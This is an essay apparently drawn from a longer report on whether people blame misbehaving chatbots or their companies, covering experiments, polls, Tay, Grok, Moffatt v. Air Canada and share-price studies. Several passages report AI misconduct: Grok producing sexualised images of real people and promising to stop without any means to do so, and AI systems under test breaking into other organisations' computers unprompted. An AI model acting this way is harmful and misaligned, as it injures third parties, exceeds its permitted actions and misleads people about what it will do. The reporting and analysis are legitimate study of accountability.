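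Whether the correlation of −0.68 is strong evidence depends on the rating method. The abstract states only that participants "provided ratings of responsibility to multiple actors". If they divided a fixed total among three parties, we should expect a correlation of about −0.5 from the format alone, and one closer to −1 if they mostly agreed about the third party's share, so −0.68 would be unremarkable. If they rated each party separately, the correlation would be the best evidence available that people treat the AI and its company as alternatives, and it would conflict with most of the other independent ratings.

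Another gap in the argument is that the correlation compares participants with one another, so it doesn't establish that making the assistant more human caused anyone to hold the company less responsible. That would require comparing participants' ratings of the company's responsibility across the three versions of the assistant, and Mello and colleagues' abstract compares the versions only on blame of the AI.

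The claim that companies stand to gain from humanlike chatbots is better supported. In a separate study, 309 people talked to a chatbot whose language was more or less humanlike, and participants trusted the more humanlike version more on every measure. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to make their chatbots sound like people, even if doing so never deflects blame.

### "Dr. A.I. made an error"

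Grammar can also make an AI seem humanlike. "The AI recommended a dangerous cure" presents the AI as the one acting, in a way that "a dangerous recommendation was generated by the AI" does not. The headlines that described Grok as apologising for its pictures used the first kind of sentence, and critics feared they would take attention away from xAI's executives.

*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) describes an experiment in which 122 students at the University of South Carolina read about Dr. A.I., a language model whose advice on curing a cold put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error" and "tried" to give accurate advice based on what it "knew". In the other, the company had designed it to give such advice, and the program generated the recommendation. The students then rated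 the AI, the company and the patients separately, from 1 to 100.

On average, the wording made almost no difference. The AI scored 49.9 for responsibility when it was the subject of the sentences and 49.1 when it was not. The company scored 72.1 and 69.3, so students held it slightly more responsible when the AI was the subject. The wording had effects only in statistical models that included each student's experience with AI. In those models, making the AI the subject led inexperienced students to hold it more responsible. It also led students to hold the company less responsible, and this effect was stronger among experienced students. If blame were moving from the company to the AI, we would expect both changes in the same people.

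The paper's title therefore overstates its results. The experiment may also have been too weak a test of the grammar's effect, because both versions called the system Dr. A.I. and ended with the families preparing to sue the company. The lawsuit reminds readers of the company regardless of the grammar, and real headlines don't always include such a reminder.

The students also disagreed more than the averages show. The most common score for the AI was 0, followed by 50 and then 100. Many of those who gave these scores were probably deciding whether a program can be responsible for anything, and changing the verb is unlikely to settle that.

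### People who blame both

The largest set of independent ratings comes from an older project, *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), which included three studies with 1,153 participants in all. In one story, a firm's AI rejects a job applicant. In others, a hospital's AI classifies a patient as non-critical, and in some versions the patient then dies. Participants rated how much blame the AI, its developer and the organisation using it each deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6.

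They also explained their ratings of the AI's blame in their own words. Lima and colleagues sorted these explanations by theme and checked how each theme related to the three ratings. People who stressed the machine's part in the decision, or wrote that the system was to blame, rated the AI's blame almost 1.8 points higher. They also blamed the developer about a third of a point more, while their blame of the organisation using the system hardly differed. Lima and colleagues concluded that "blaming the AI system did not shift blame away from the developer".

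A smaller group rejected the idea of blaming software and gave the AI almost no blame. They also blamed the developer slightly less than others did, although that difference could be chance.

There is also some sign in the same data of a trade-off between blaming the AI and blaming the developer. People who pointed out that humans had programmed the system blamed the AI about a point less and the developer half a point more. Combining the three studies, Lima and colleagues also write that participants who didn't mention the developer or user blamed the machine and so judged the humans less harshly. The individual studies only partly support this. Participants who mentioned the humans blamed the developer more in the second study, but there was no clear difference in the first or third. How much people blame the developer seems to depend more on who they think controls the system than on how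 annoyed they are with the machine.

The most useful result for cases like Tay and Grok comes from the versions in which the AI behaved offensively, explaining its decision by saying that Taylor was a woman. Participants thought this was much more unfair, and they blamed the developer more and the organisation using the system somewhat more. Across the three studies, their blame of the AI barely changed.

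Participants also gave the AI some of the duty to make sure that such decisions were correct, but they gave the humans considerably more. In the third study, the AI averaged 3.3 out of 6, the developer 4.3 and the hospital 4.9.

When people rate each party separately, blame sometimes shifts between parties, though not always away from the company. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked participants to rate each party's blame from 0 to 100 in a story about a hacked bank. When a user had told an AI only to make money and the AI chose to hack accounts, 50 participants gave the AI an average score of 78 and the user 45. In a later study, where the user had ordered the hacking, the AI averaged 47 and the user 87.

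Carro and Lagnado then added the developer to the story. Participants saw the developer as an important cause of the loss, even though it was far removed from the theft. They lowered their ratings of the user as a cause, but not of the AI. These ratings were about causes, and people can think that someone helped cause a loss without blaming them for it. Still, the result bears on Musk's argument that the person who asked for a picture is to blame for it. Judging by the hacking story, many people would agree with him about users who spell out exactly what they want, but they might agree less if reminded that a company built the tool.

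*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) did find that blaming a machine reduces blame of a human, and vice versa. Its three studies, with 628 participants, covered driving, medicine and military decisions, and the effect appeared in the last one. But the human and the machine in these studies acted independently, so the fault of one could excuse the other, as when two drivers collide. A chatbot's fault doesn't excuse its company in the same way, because it is usually evidence of something the company did or failed to do. This may be why participants who blamed the AI in the hiring and hospital stories did not blame its developer any less.

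### What mock jurors do with the AI's share

Under American tort law, which covers compensation for harm, an AI system isn't a legal person, so it can't be sued or pay damages. A court has to divide blame into shares, and jurors who feel that the AI was partly at fault have to assign its share to someone else.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied how people reassign an AI's share of the blame. They recruited 199 people in the United States to act as jurors and gave each of them two of four cases. The cases involved a scammer who used AI to fake a kidnapping, an AI that drew up a diet that harmed a man with kidney trouble, an AI that leaked an author's manuscript, and an AI that deleted a business's files. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. Then they learned that the AI could not legally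 bear any fault, and divided it again among the other three.

Of the 190 jurors who passed a comprehension check on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one of them. Jurors faulted the AI much more often in the manuscript and deleted-files cases, where the deployer had also contributed to the harm, than in the kidnapping and diet cases, where the deployer had not. So jurors tended to blame the AI in the cases where they also had reason to blame the company. But the AI also did more of the damage itself in those cases, and it is hard to say which difference led jurors to blame it more often.

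Some jurors did excuse the company because of the AI. One gave the AI 65% of the fault for the deleted files and saw no reason to blame its company separately, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another reasoned that the AI could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it, but still gave the AI 35% of the fault.

In the first round, three jurors happened to divide the fault for the leaked manuscript the same way, with 10% for the victim, 40% for the deployer, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. Each then treated the AI's 15% differently.

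| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, all three jurors | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second round, juror P167 | 10% | 55% | 35% | Excluded |
| Second round, juror P099 | 12% | 47% | 41% | Excluded |
| Second round, juror P033 | 25% | 30% | 45% | Excluded |

P167 gave the whole 15% to the deployer, which is right if a company should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee. By that standard, the other two jurors moved blame from the AI to the victim and the user, a process Nguyen and colleagues call leakage.

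But when the AI was removed, P099 divided its 15% of the fault among the other three parties roughly in proportion to their existing shares. Dividing each share by 0.85, to bring the total back to 100%, raises the victim's from 10% to 11.8%, the deployer's from 40% to 47.1% and the user's from 35% to 41.2%. P099's answer matches these figures to the nearest whole number, so no party's blame grew or shrank noticeably relative to the others'. Only P033 went further, raising the victim's and the user's shares well above these figures and cutting the deployer's share below what it had been when the AI was included.

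This is why Nguyen and colleagues give two very different totals. If the deployer should have absorbed all of the AI's fault, then fault leaked from the AI to the victim or the user in 73% of the answers that blamed the AI (71 of 97). By the proportional standard, it leaked in 27% (26 of 95). The second total excludes two answers that gave the AI all of the fault, because they had no other shares to scale up. Both totals leave out very small changes.

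The 73% includes people like P099, whose second answer put more blame on the deployer than their first, so it is not the proportion of jurors who protected the company. The 27% is a better estimate of how often jurors moved blame towards the victim or user. Some of those shifts may also be ordinary inconsistency, since no comparison group divided the fault twice without hearing about the AI's legal status.

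When blame shifts from the deployer to the user or the victim, the deployer pays less and the victim may recover less. In a state where the victim's share of the fault reduces the compensation and each defendant pays only for its own share, P167's division of blame for a $100,000 loss would mean that the deployer pays $55,000 and the victim recovers up to $90,000. Under P033's division, the deployer would pay $30,000, and the victim could recover at most $75,000, including $45,000 from a user who might not have it. Nguyen and colleagues propose making every careless deployer or user of generative AI liable for the full compensation, but they concede that this would not help when blame shifts only to the victim.

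Jurors' tendency to see AI as humanlike was also only weakly correlated with how much fault they gave to the AI (0.12 for seeing AI as able to plan and control itself, and 0.11 for seeing it as able to feel). This may not contradict Joo, because the jurors were rating the AI systems they used in daily life, not the one in the case, and two thirds of them rated those systems as having no capacity to feel. The result suggests that a person can blame an AI without believing that it has much of a mind. Several jurors blamed the AI in the case for a lack of care, much as they would have blamed a careless person.

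### Opinion polls

Polls have far more respondents than these experiments, but their questions are cruder. The polling company YouGov asked more than 18,000 consumers in 17 markets who is most to blame when a company's chatbot gives customers inaccurate information. Most (54%) chose the company using the chatbot, 26% chose the chatbot's developer, 3% chose the customers, and 3% thought nobody was to blame.

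That means four fifths of respondents blamed one company or the other. However, YouGov's reported answers don't include the chatbot, so we can't tell from the poll how many people would have picked it. Asking which party is most to blame is also the strictest kind of fixed-sum question, because all of the blame goes to one party. Someone who held the deployer 51% responsible and the developer 49% would count only towards the deployer.

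In the same poll, 71% of respondents thought that companies should generally be responsible for wrong information from their chatbots, compared with 76% for human customer service staff and 79% for a company's website. So if chatbots protect companies from blame, they don't protect them much more than employees do. The differences between countries were larger, with 81% in Great Britain holding companies responsible for their chatbots and 57% in France.

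In 2026, YouGov polled Britons after AI systems had, without being told to, broken into other organisations' computers while their developers were testing them. Asked who was most responsible, 56% named the company that had built and deployed the AI, 14% the individual researchers or engineers, 8% the government and 7% the organisation whose computers were breached. The reported answers again did not include the AI itself. Most respondents (64%) wanted companies to be legally liable for damage caused by their AI.

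### From vignettes to real outcries

The experiments give little support to the idea that anger at a chatbot reduces anger at its company. The company's share of the blame shrinks mainly when participants have to divide a fixed total, and it holds steady in most of the ratings where they judge each party separately. But the participants were paid volunteers and students judging invented companies after reading a paragraph or two. The outcries over Tay and Grok differ from these experiments in ways that could change the answer.

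Hardly any of the vignettes involve a chatbot that says something vile. The closest is probably Joo's story about an AI that displayed discriminatory attitudes towards disabled people. In that story, the link between seeing a mind in the AI and blaming it was stronger than in the others. Nguyen and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Shank and DeSanti, with vignettes based on publicised AI failures. When the failure was a moral violation, participants thought worse of what the AI had done, but not of what the organisation, programmers or users had done. This is hard to reconcile with the reaction to the sexist hiring system, where the developer got the extra blame. Perhaps the results differ because participants in the hiring study could see a reason that somebody must have built into the system, but nobody has tested this.

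Researchers also remind participants that the company exists by asking about it, while people posting angrily on X get no such reminder. In the hiring and hospital studies, only 37% to 44% of participants mentioned the AI's developer or user when explaining how much they blamed the AI, even though the survey included questions about both. The rest were quite willing to blame those parties when asked about them. Someone who posts only about Grok may likewise hold xAI fully responsible and see no need to mention it. If so, counting posts that name the company would underestimate how many people blame it.

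Joo measured blame as a judgement about responsibility, and notes that anger may follow a different pattern. In the second study, participants blamed the AI with the dog and the favourite film more than the nameless one, but didn't like or trust it any more or less. Public outcry is largely anger, so measuring calm judgements may miss the anger that a company notices.

In January 2026, during the scandal over Grok's pictures, YouGov found that 96% of Britons thought AI companies should not be allowed to generate "undressed" images of children, and 87% thought the same about adults. Yet opinions of Elon Musk were about the same as in September, with 13% favourable and 73% unfavourable, and opinions of X had hardly changed since the previous January. People may have blamed Grok or its users instead of Musk, but it is at least as likely that those who already disliked him had little room to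 dislike him more. YouGov did not ask whom people blamed for the pictures, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

Vignettes also hold constant the number of people who are angry, and that number may matter more in an outcry than how each person divides the blame. A chatbot with a name and a personality makes a better story than a faulty program, so it may draw more complaints. Suppose a thousand people complain about a dull chatbot and put 60% of the blame on its company, while three thousand complain about a lively one and put 50% on its company. If we crudely measure total blame by multiplying the number of complaints by the company's share, the lively chatbot's company faces two and a half times as much, even though each of its critics assigns it a smaller share.

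## Can blaming the chatbot count as blaming the company?

A survey can ask people whom they blame, but nobody asked the X users who were angry about Grok's pictures in January 2026. If one of them wrote "Grok is disgusting" under an altered photograph, she might have been blaming xAI, Grok or both. The difference matters because, of the two, only xAI can answer for what it did.

### Three meanings of "Grok is disgusting"

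She may have been using Grok's name to mean the company, as people say "the White House" when they mean the president's staff. If so, she was disgusted that xAI had released a tool that undresses strangers and left it running, and "xAI is disgusting" would have expressed the same thought. If she learned that another company had built and run the tool, she would complain about that company instead.

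She may have been criticising Grok's behaviour to put pressure on xAI. A restaurant critic who calls the soup disgusting expects the kitchen to read the review, and isn't blaming the soup. Unlike the shorthand reading, this one doesn't require her to think that xAI did wrong. She can want xAI to fix a fault even if she believes nobody could have foreseen it.

Or she may have meant that Grok itself was to blame, as a man would be if he had drawn the picture. People seem quite ready to blame a machine in this literal way, though it sounds eccentric. In the experiments by Meier and colleagues, participants' blame depended on whether an agent had broken a norm, not on whether it was a human or a machine.

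Different things would satisfy her in each case. If she was using shorthand, she would want an explanation and an apology from xAI. If she was applying pressure, she would want Grok to refuse such requests, and might not care how xAI's executives felt about it. If she literally blamed Grok, only Grok could make amends, and it can offer only generated text, like the apology it wrote on request that month, which required nothing of xAI.

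Most people who get angry at a chatbot have probably never decided whether they blame the chatbot or the company. In *Rage Against the Machine*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Elizabeth Cargile Williams suggests that the target of such anger depends on the machine. A supermarket self-checkout that locks and calls an attendant fairly directly reflects the chain's wish to prevent theft. ChatGPT's creators don't directly determine its answers, so Williams thinks that a user disgusted by an answer is reacting to the technology itself and not merely to its makers. Grok has produced faults of both kinds. Its remarks about "white genocide" came from an instruction that someone at xAI had inserted, but nobody has traced its Holocaust denial in French to any instruction.

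Philosophers disagree about whether it could ever be correct to literally blame an AI system. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte argue that an AI system's behaviour can show its "quality of will", roughly how much it cares about what matters morally, and that the system can be blameworthy for that behaviour. Christian List, in *Group agency and artificial intelligence*, tentatively argues that AI systems, like companies, might qualify as responsible agents under certain conditions. Williams doubts that today's machines qualify, because they cannot reason with us about the norms they break. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, argue that current systems cannot be responsible, because responsibility requires intention, moral understanding and the capacity to repair a wrong.

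### The case for blaming the machine anyway

Altehenger and Menges try to avoid that dispute by asking if blaming an AI system makes sense, whether or not the system deserves it. Their premises are that blame does several valuable things for us, and that if it would still do enough of them when aimed at a new kind of target, we have a *pro tanto* reason to aim it there, meaning a reason that other reasons can outweigh. They then examine six functions of blame to see which ones it can still serve when the target is an AI system.

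They discard retribution, which they doubt would work on present systems and see no value in anyway. Blame can change a system's behaviour only if the system has some way to take it in. They are more confident about the other four functions:

- **Conversation.** People still condemn slaveholders and Nazis who died long ago, and doing so improves the moral judgement of the living. We could discuss a driverless car that puts its passengers' hurry above pedestrians' safety in the same way.
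- **Protest.** By blaming, people put on record that the victim should not have been treated like this, even if the wrongdoer will never understand.
- **Signalling.** Someone who objects to a racist joke shows the victim and the bystanders where she stands.
- **Managing relationships.** A household that relies on software to plan its staff's work, and finds that the software has started neglecting the job, needs to stop relying on it.

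They conclude that we have some reason to blame AI systems. The X user's post is a good example because it shows the woman in the photograph that somebody is on her side, and it would do so even if Grok registered nothing.

The argument assumes that many existing AI systems are agents in a minimal sense, with something like beliefs and goals that they act on. Some readers will reject this assumption, but without it the argument would also justify blaming a parking meter, since people can signal their values by cursing one.

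A larger limitation is that protest, conversation and signalling mostly work on an audience, so they would work at least as well if the post named xAI. Altehenger and Menges give a reason to blame Grok, but no reason to blame it rather than a company that can reply. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) surveys what philosophers think blame is for. Several of the accounts it covers have a "call and response" structure, in which the person who blames wants the wrongdoer to take the message in and perhaps feel remorse. Grok can write remorseful sentences, but only someone who worked on the pictures at xAI could feel remorse about them.

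Managing relationships is different, because a cancelled subscription costs xAI the same whether the subscriber thinks Grok is wicked or thinks Musk is.

### Whose behaviour does the blame change?

Altehenger and Menges describe two ways blame might change what an AI system does. In one, a human supervisor receives complaints through the system and reprograms it in response. The chatbot then does little more than pass complaints on. The supervisor can ignore them, so blame has to change what the supervisor does before it can change what the chatbot does.

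The other way blame could change a chatbot is for the system to learn from it directly. After training on a large "blame database", it would use further instances of blame to update its own responses. The company would still make the important decisions, but before the outcry instead of after it. Somebody has to assemble the database, decide which angry posts are sincere and which are trolling, and choose what counts as a better response. Tay showed what can happen when a company lets users teach a chatbot without making those choices well.

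Altehenger and Menges expect such learning in the future and acknowledge significant technical challenges. A chatbot with frozen weights can only be changed by reprogramming. So although they present behaviour change as a possible reason to blame the machine, for today's chatbots it is a reason to put pressure on the people who run them. That pressure works only if those people are willing to listen.

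### Control after release

Companies often object that they did not write the offending words. Voinea, Register and colleagues test this objection by comparing chatbots with novels and video games. The comparison uses a modest standard of responsibility, under which people must avoid acts and omissions that a reasonably prudent person could foresee contributing to harm.

Voinea and colleagues conclude that a company can be responsible for a chatbot's harms even though it can't predict or fully control each reply. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, there were reports of more suicides among young men. Goethe had written every word, but he couldn't watch his readers or alter the copies they had bought. A games studio shares some control over the content with its players, and can study how they behave and send out corrections. A chatbot's developer determines even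 less of the content, because the user and the model produce it together, but it can monitor individual conversations as they happen and change the product at any time. For example, when chatbots on the companion app Replika sexually harassed users, the app's maker updated them to reduce erotic role-play.

They were writing mainly about chatbots that harm their own users, for example by encouraging suicide. The argument extends easily to Grok's public posts on X, which xAI could read like everyone else. They acknowledge that the argument has limits, because monitoring software often misses sarcasm and context, and some harms are unforeseeable. A company has to take reasonable steps, but it doesn't have to prevent every vile reply. If serious harms keep recurring, though, the reasonable step may be to withdraw the chatbot.

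Under this standard, a public complaint can matter whatever the person complaining had in mind, because it makes the next instance of the fault foreseeable. xAI might have argued that it did not anticipate the first few bikini pictures, but it could hardly argue that in January, when complaints were all over its sister company's platform. Users who blamed Grok itself also helped to put xAI on notice.

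### What the tribunal decided about Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline tried to avoid liability for its chatbot's statement. On the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to another page of the website, which stated that the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but got no refund. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

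Air Canada told the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that "in effect" the airline was suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". The idea of a separate legal entity is Rivers's interpretation of the defence. As he records it, the airline's argument also covered human representatives, and the airline never explained its reasoning.

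Rivers rejected the argument. He wrote that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

The ruling is weak support for a general rule. Hedley, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other law academics, described it as a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada, represented by an employee, did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked or give it a copy of the contract terms the airline was relying on. Moffatt also had to show that the airline owed a customer a duty of care, that Moffatt had relied on the answer, and that this had cost money. A woman whose photograph Grok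 altered would have trouble showing any of that, because she may not be a customer and did not rely on anything Grok said. Rivers decided only that the deployer was liable, and did not discuss whether another company had built the chatbot.

### Promises that nobody at the company made

Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that companies cannot take over all of a chatbot's responsibilities. He focuses on speech acts, which are things people do by speaking, such as asserting, promising and ordering. Many speech acts create obligations to particular people. For example, someone who promises a neighbour to mow their lawn owes this only to that neighbour.

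Other philosophers, such as Philip Nickel, treat the chatbot as a proxy, so that any promise it makes is really made by a person or company, or by nobody. Löhr accepts this for simple transactions. If a customer orders chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology. But he also imagines a future Alexa that adapts to its owner over a year or so. The owner tells it to turn the oven on at six and comes home to cold food. In Löhr's view, the owner cannot reasonably resent Amazon. Amazon sold the device as something that makes mistakes while it learns, so it isn't defective, and Amazon has no control over what it does on a particular evening.

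The owner seems to be due an apology, but neither Amazon nor anyone else seems to owe one. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap. He prefers to close it by broadening our idea of responsibility to include certain chatbots. We could instead deny that chatbots ever really promise or assert anything, but that would leave us with no words for what they do.

Voinea and colleagues would answer that a company can be responsible for the harm a chatbot's reply does without having control over each reply. *Moffatt* also looks like a counterexample, because the tribunal made the company pay one person who had relied on an assertion the chatbot made to that person. Löhr could reply that Air Canada's chatbot was helping with a purchase, much like the Alexa that takes the order for chocolate. But his oven example also depends on a product that keeps learning after its owner takes it home, and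 most chatbots in public use don't learn that way.

Löhr himself writes that companies will take responsibility for racist or sexist output, such as Tay's, because they can fix the problem. He also accepts that Amazon would be liable for a defective product if Alexa went on giving false information for months. So even if he is right about the oven, the gap he describes does not excuse xAI for Grok's antisemitic posts.

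Löhr's argument better fits Grok's promise to Ashley St. Clair that it would stop making sexualised pictures of her. There is no sign that anyone at xAI approved that promise, and Grok had no means of keeping it. If Grok was xAI's proxy, xAI broke its word to her. Grok itself may have owed her something if Löhr is right, but that is not much use to her. She would do better to complain that xAI released a defective product, a chatbot that makes promises it cannot keep. Löhr agrees that such complaints should go to the company.

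### Does blaming the chatbot help its makers escape?

Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, argues that people who treat AI as a moral agent forget that it is a tool built by others with clear interests, often corporate ones. Humanising the tool, he argues, makes it easier for its builders to dodge responsibility. He thinks our vocabulary already encourages the mistake, since we say that chatbots "hallucinate" but, as far as he knows, nobody habitually calls industrial machines "strong" for lifting more than a person can. Ball (2026), in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, quotes the journalist Parker Molloy, who similarly called such framing in the reporting of Grok's apology "a gift to tech companies".

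This is a good objection to literal blame. It is weaker against blame used as shorthand or pressure, since people who blame in those ways already have the company in mind. But readers often can't tell which kind of blame they are reading, and a company can respond to whichever kind suits it. When people were angry about Tay, Microsoft at first responded as if the complaint were about the chatbot's progress, describing it as a machine that was still learning. A company can do this even when the public blames the company heavily, so the experiments in which blame of the company mostly held steady don't fully answer Wasserziehr.

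Altehenger and Menges call it "a valid worry" that blaming an AI system may let the real culprit off, and they make three replies. Their reason for blaming AI systems is only *pro tanto*, so this risk may outweigh it. Sometimes no person or company is blameworthy, so blaming the system lets nobody off. And sometimes blaming the system is worthwhile even though a culprit exists, because the victim needs support immediately and the culprit is out of reach.

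Their point about cases without a culprit does little to defend blaming Tay or Grok, because each had a company that could have prevented much of the harm. The point about immediate support is more relevant. A bystander who saw Grok's picture appear in a thread could object to it there immediately, while xAI's executives were absent. But she could also have blamed xAI in the same reply by adding a few words.

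Killoran and Park agree with Wasserziehr that we should not hold AI responsible, but they think that dismissing all blame of AI as scapegoating wastes useful information. They propose that institutions sort this blame by what it reveals. Complaints such as "I don't know how it works" suggest that the system is too opaque. Complaints about being overruled suggest that it has taken too much authority from people. Moral condemnation suggests that the system's design, training or deployment has allowed something that most people find unacceptable.

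"Grok is disgusting" is clearly condemnation, and classifying it that way might stop a company from treating it as a request for better instructions, but would not reveal the cause of the fault. xAI had to test Grok's instructions to explain the posts of July 2025. Killoran and Park also offer no evidence that institutions correct faults sooner when they analyse blame like this. Even if they do, a company can study public anger as data and still do nothing about it.

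### When blame of the model holds the company to account

People don't have to agree about what Grok is before their anger at it can count against xAI. But three conditions have to hold.

Others must understand the blame as addressed to the company, and their understanding matters more than the speaker's intention. A post by someone who thinks Grok is truly wicked becomes a complaint about xAI once a journalist or regulator takes it to the company, but a post that uses "Grok" as shorthand for xAI achieves little if everyone thinks it is only about the chatbot. Directing blame at a company is harder when two companies are involved. If a bank's chatbot insults a customer and runs on another company's model, the bank and the developer can each point to the other. Rivers's reasoning suggests starting with the bank, because the chatbot is part of its website.

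For blame of the chatbot to count as blame of the company, the company must also be required to explain itself to someone who can reject the explanation. Microsoft's apology for Tay was a real explanation, but Peter Lee could choose what to take responsibility for, and he chose poor foresight. Apple demanded a plan for better moderation of X and Grok, and rejected the first version. Grok's generated apology does not meet this condition, because nobody at xAI had to explain anything.

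Finally, the company must be the one to repair the chatbot, withdraw it or pay for the harm. Suspending the users who asked for the pictures may be fair, but it doesn't remedy the company's part. Some repairs also burden blameless users as well as the company. When Microsoft blocked religion as a topic for Zo, the chatbot turned away users including one who said she was bullied for being Muslim.

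Moffatt's complaint met all three conditions. It went to Air Canada with a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, the tribunal made the airline respond, and the airline had to pay. Nothing in the ruling suggests that Moffatt blamed the chatbot. The X user who wrote "Grok is disgusting" could have met the first condition herself by naming xAI, but she would have needed help from people with power over the company to meet the other two.

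## What makes a company act on an outcry?

A tribunal could order Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt. Most people who are angry at a chatbot have no such help, and the company behind it can ignore them unless their anger moves customers, investors, regulators, employees, business partners or others the company depends on. Some executives will act simply because they are ashamed, but outsiders can seldom observe that and can often find records of harm to the business.

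### Lost customers and advertisers

A company loses money as soon as a user cancels a subscription, but neither Microsoft nor xAI has published how many people left because of Sydney or Grok, so the evidence is mostly indirect. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of documented failures of language model applications, reports that deployers faced severe consequences in about a fifth of the incidents that damaged their reputation. Often they took the chatbot offline. Examples include Tay and the chatbots of the delivery company DPD and a Chevrolet dealership in California. The share is probably lower for chatbot faults in general, because people are more likely to document an incident that ends badly for the company. What the company sells also matters, because DPD loses little by switching off a chatbot, while xAI would be switching off its main product.

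Advertisers can leave faster than subscribers, and a company loses more money when one does. In November 2023, Apple, Disney and other large companies paused their advertising on X after its owner, Elon Musk, endorsed an antisemitic post. Musk swore at them from a conference stage, and X later sued an advertising industry group over what it called an illegal boycott. The advertisers were objecting to Musk's words, not a chatbot's, but his reaction suggests that an owner willing to lose the money can refuse to give way.

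### Share prices after AI incidents

A fall in the share price might make a listed company's managers act, because shareholders can punish them. Economists measure such falls with event studies. They estimate a share's expected return on each day around the event from how it normally moves with the market, then subtract that from the actual return. The sum of these differences is the cumulative abnormal return. If a share falls 3% over the chosen days and its expected fall was 1%, the cumulative abnormal return is −2%.

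In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. Small firms lost more than large ones, and recent failures cost more than older ones. Failures of accuracy cost the most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. This order suggests that investors may punish a bigoted chatbot less than an inaccurate one, since an antisemitic reply is more like a fairness failure than a wrong answer. The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

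*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average short-term loss of 21.04%, but for only five American firms. One firm's collapse could produce that average, since four losses of 2% and one of 97% average 21%. Over three days, the financial industry as a whole lost 0.13%.

Older research on corporate scandals gives a more believable range, which *Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?* (Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat, 2023) summarises as a short-term loss of about 1–2%. The paper's own event study covers 31 fines of at least €450,000 that European authorities imposed between 2020 and 2022 for data protection violations, which the paper treats as breaches of AI ethics. It measures returns from five days before each fine to five days after, and concludes that some repeat offenders and their shareholders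 become immune to fines and treat them as a price of doing business. Meta and its subsidiaries received four of the 31 fines, and earlier research had found that data breaches at Facebook had no significant effect on its share price.

A loss of 1–2% is also too small to detect in a single company. The shares in that study typically had a daily standard deviation of about 2%. Over 11 days, that adds up to about 2% × √11, or 6.6%, which would hide the effect of most scandals. Averaging over 31 events cuts this noise to about 1.2%, and averaging over 120 cuts it to 0.6%. Subtracting the market's movements reduces it a little more, so a researcher with 120 events can detect the effect.

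The best-known case of a developer's share price falling after a chatbot's error proves little about the effect of public outrage. On 8 February 2023, Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about 7.7% of its value, some $100 billion, after an advertisement for its chatbot Bard included a false claim about a space telescope. The fall was too large to be ordinary noise, but Microsoft had unveiled the new Bing the day before, and investors may have been worrying about Google's position in search. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) describes how bad news about one technology company can raise a rival's share price. If the rival is part of the index that a researcher uses to predict the company's normal return, the prediction will be too high and the loss will look bigger than it was. The case also involved no public outrage, since Bard's error was a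 mistake about astronomy.

Investors seem to care about the risks of AI in general. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, compared American companies in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Those with poor environmental, social and governance ratings did 4 percentage points worse than those with good ones, after allowing for how much each company stood to gain from AI. Ratings for social matters such as data privacy accounted for most of the link with AI. They left out technology firms, so their result concerns companies that might use AI and is little evidence of how investors treat developers.

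Particular incidents rarely show up in what companies tell their investors. American law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the companies' filings from before and after. In half of the cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. Only 1% of the incidents led a company to revise its text to refer to the incident. When Alphabet's Gemini chatbot told a student in November 2024 to die, the company had already disclosed the relevant type of risk. The paper cites research that found share prices react less when a company has disclosed the risk in advance. A general warning about harmful output could therefore soften the market's response to every later scandal, and a record of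 earlier scandals might do the same.

### Officials, employees and business partners

Regulators can penalize a company that has few customers to lose, and they seem to try harder when complaints are public. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and He, 2024) reports a field experiment in China in which citizens complained about companies that had broken pollution limits. Public complaints to the regulator on social media substantially reduced violations and emissions, while private complaints had a smaller effect. When the researchers added likes and shares to the public posts, regulators put in more effort. The experiment gives clearer evidence about publicity than a comparison of the complaints about Sydney in November 2022 and February 2023, because the polluters that faced public complaints were chosen at random. But the officials had a legal limit to enforce,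 and regulators often have no such limit when a chatbot says something vile.

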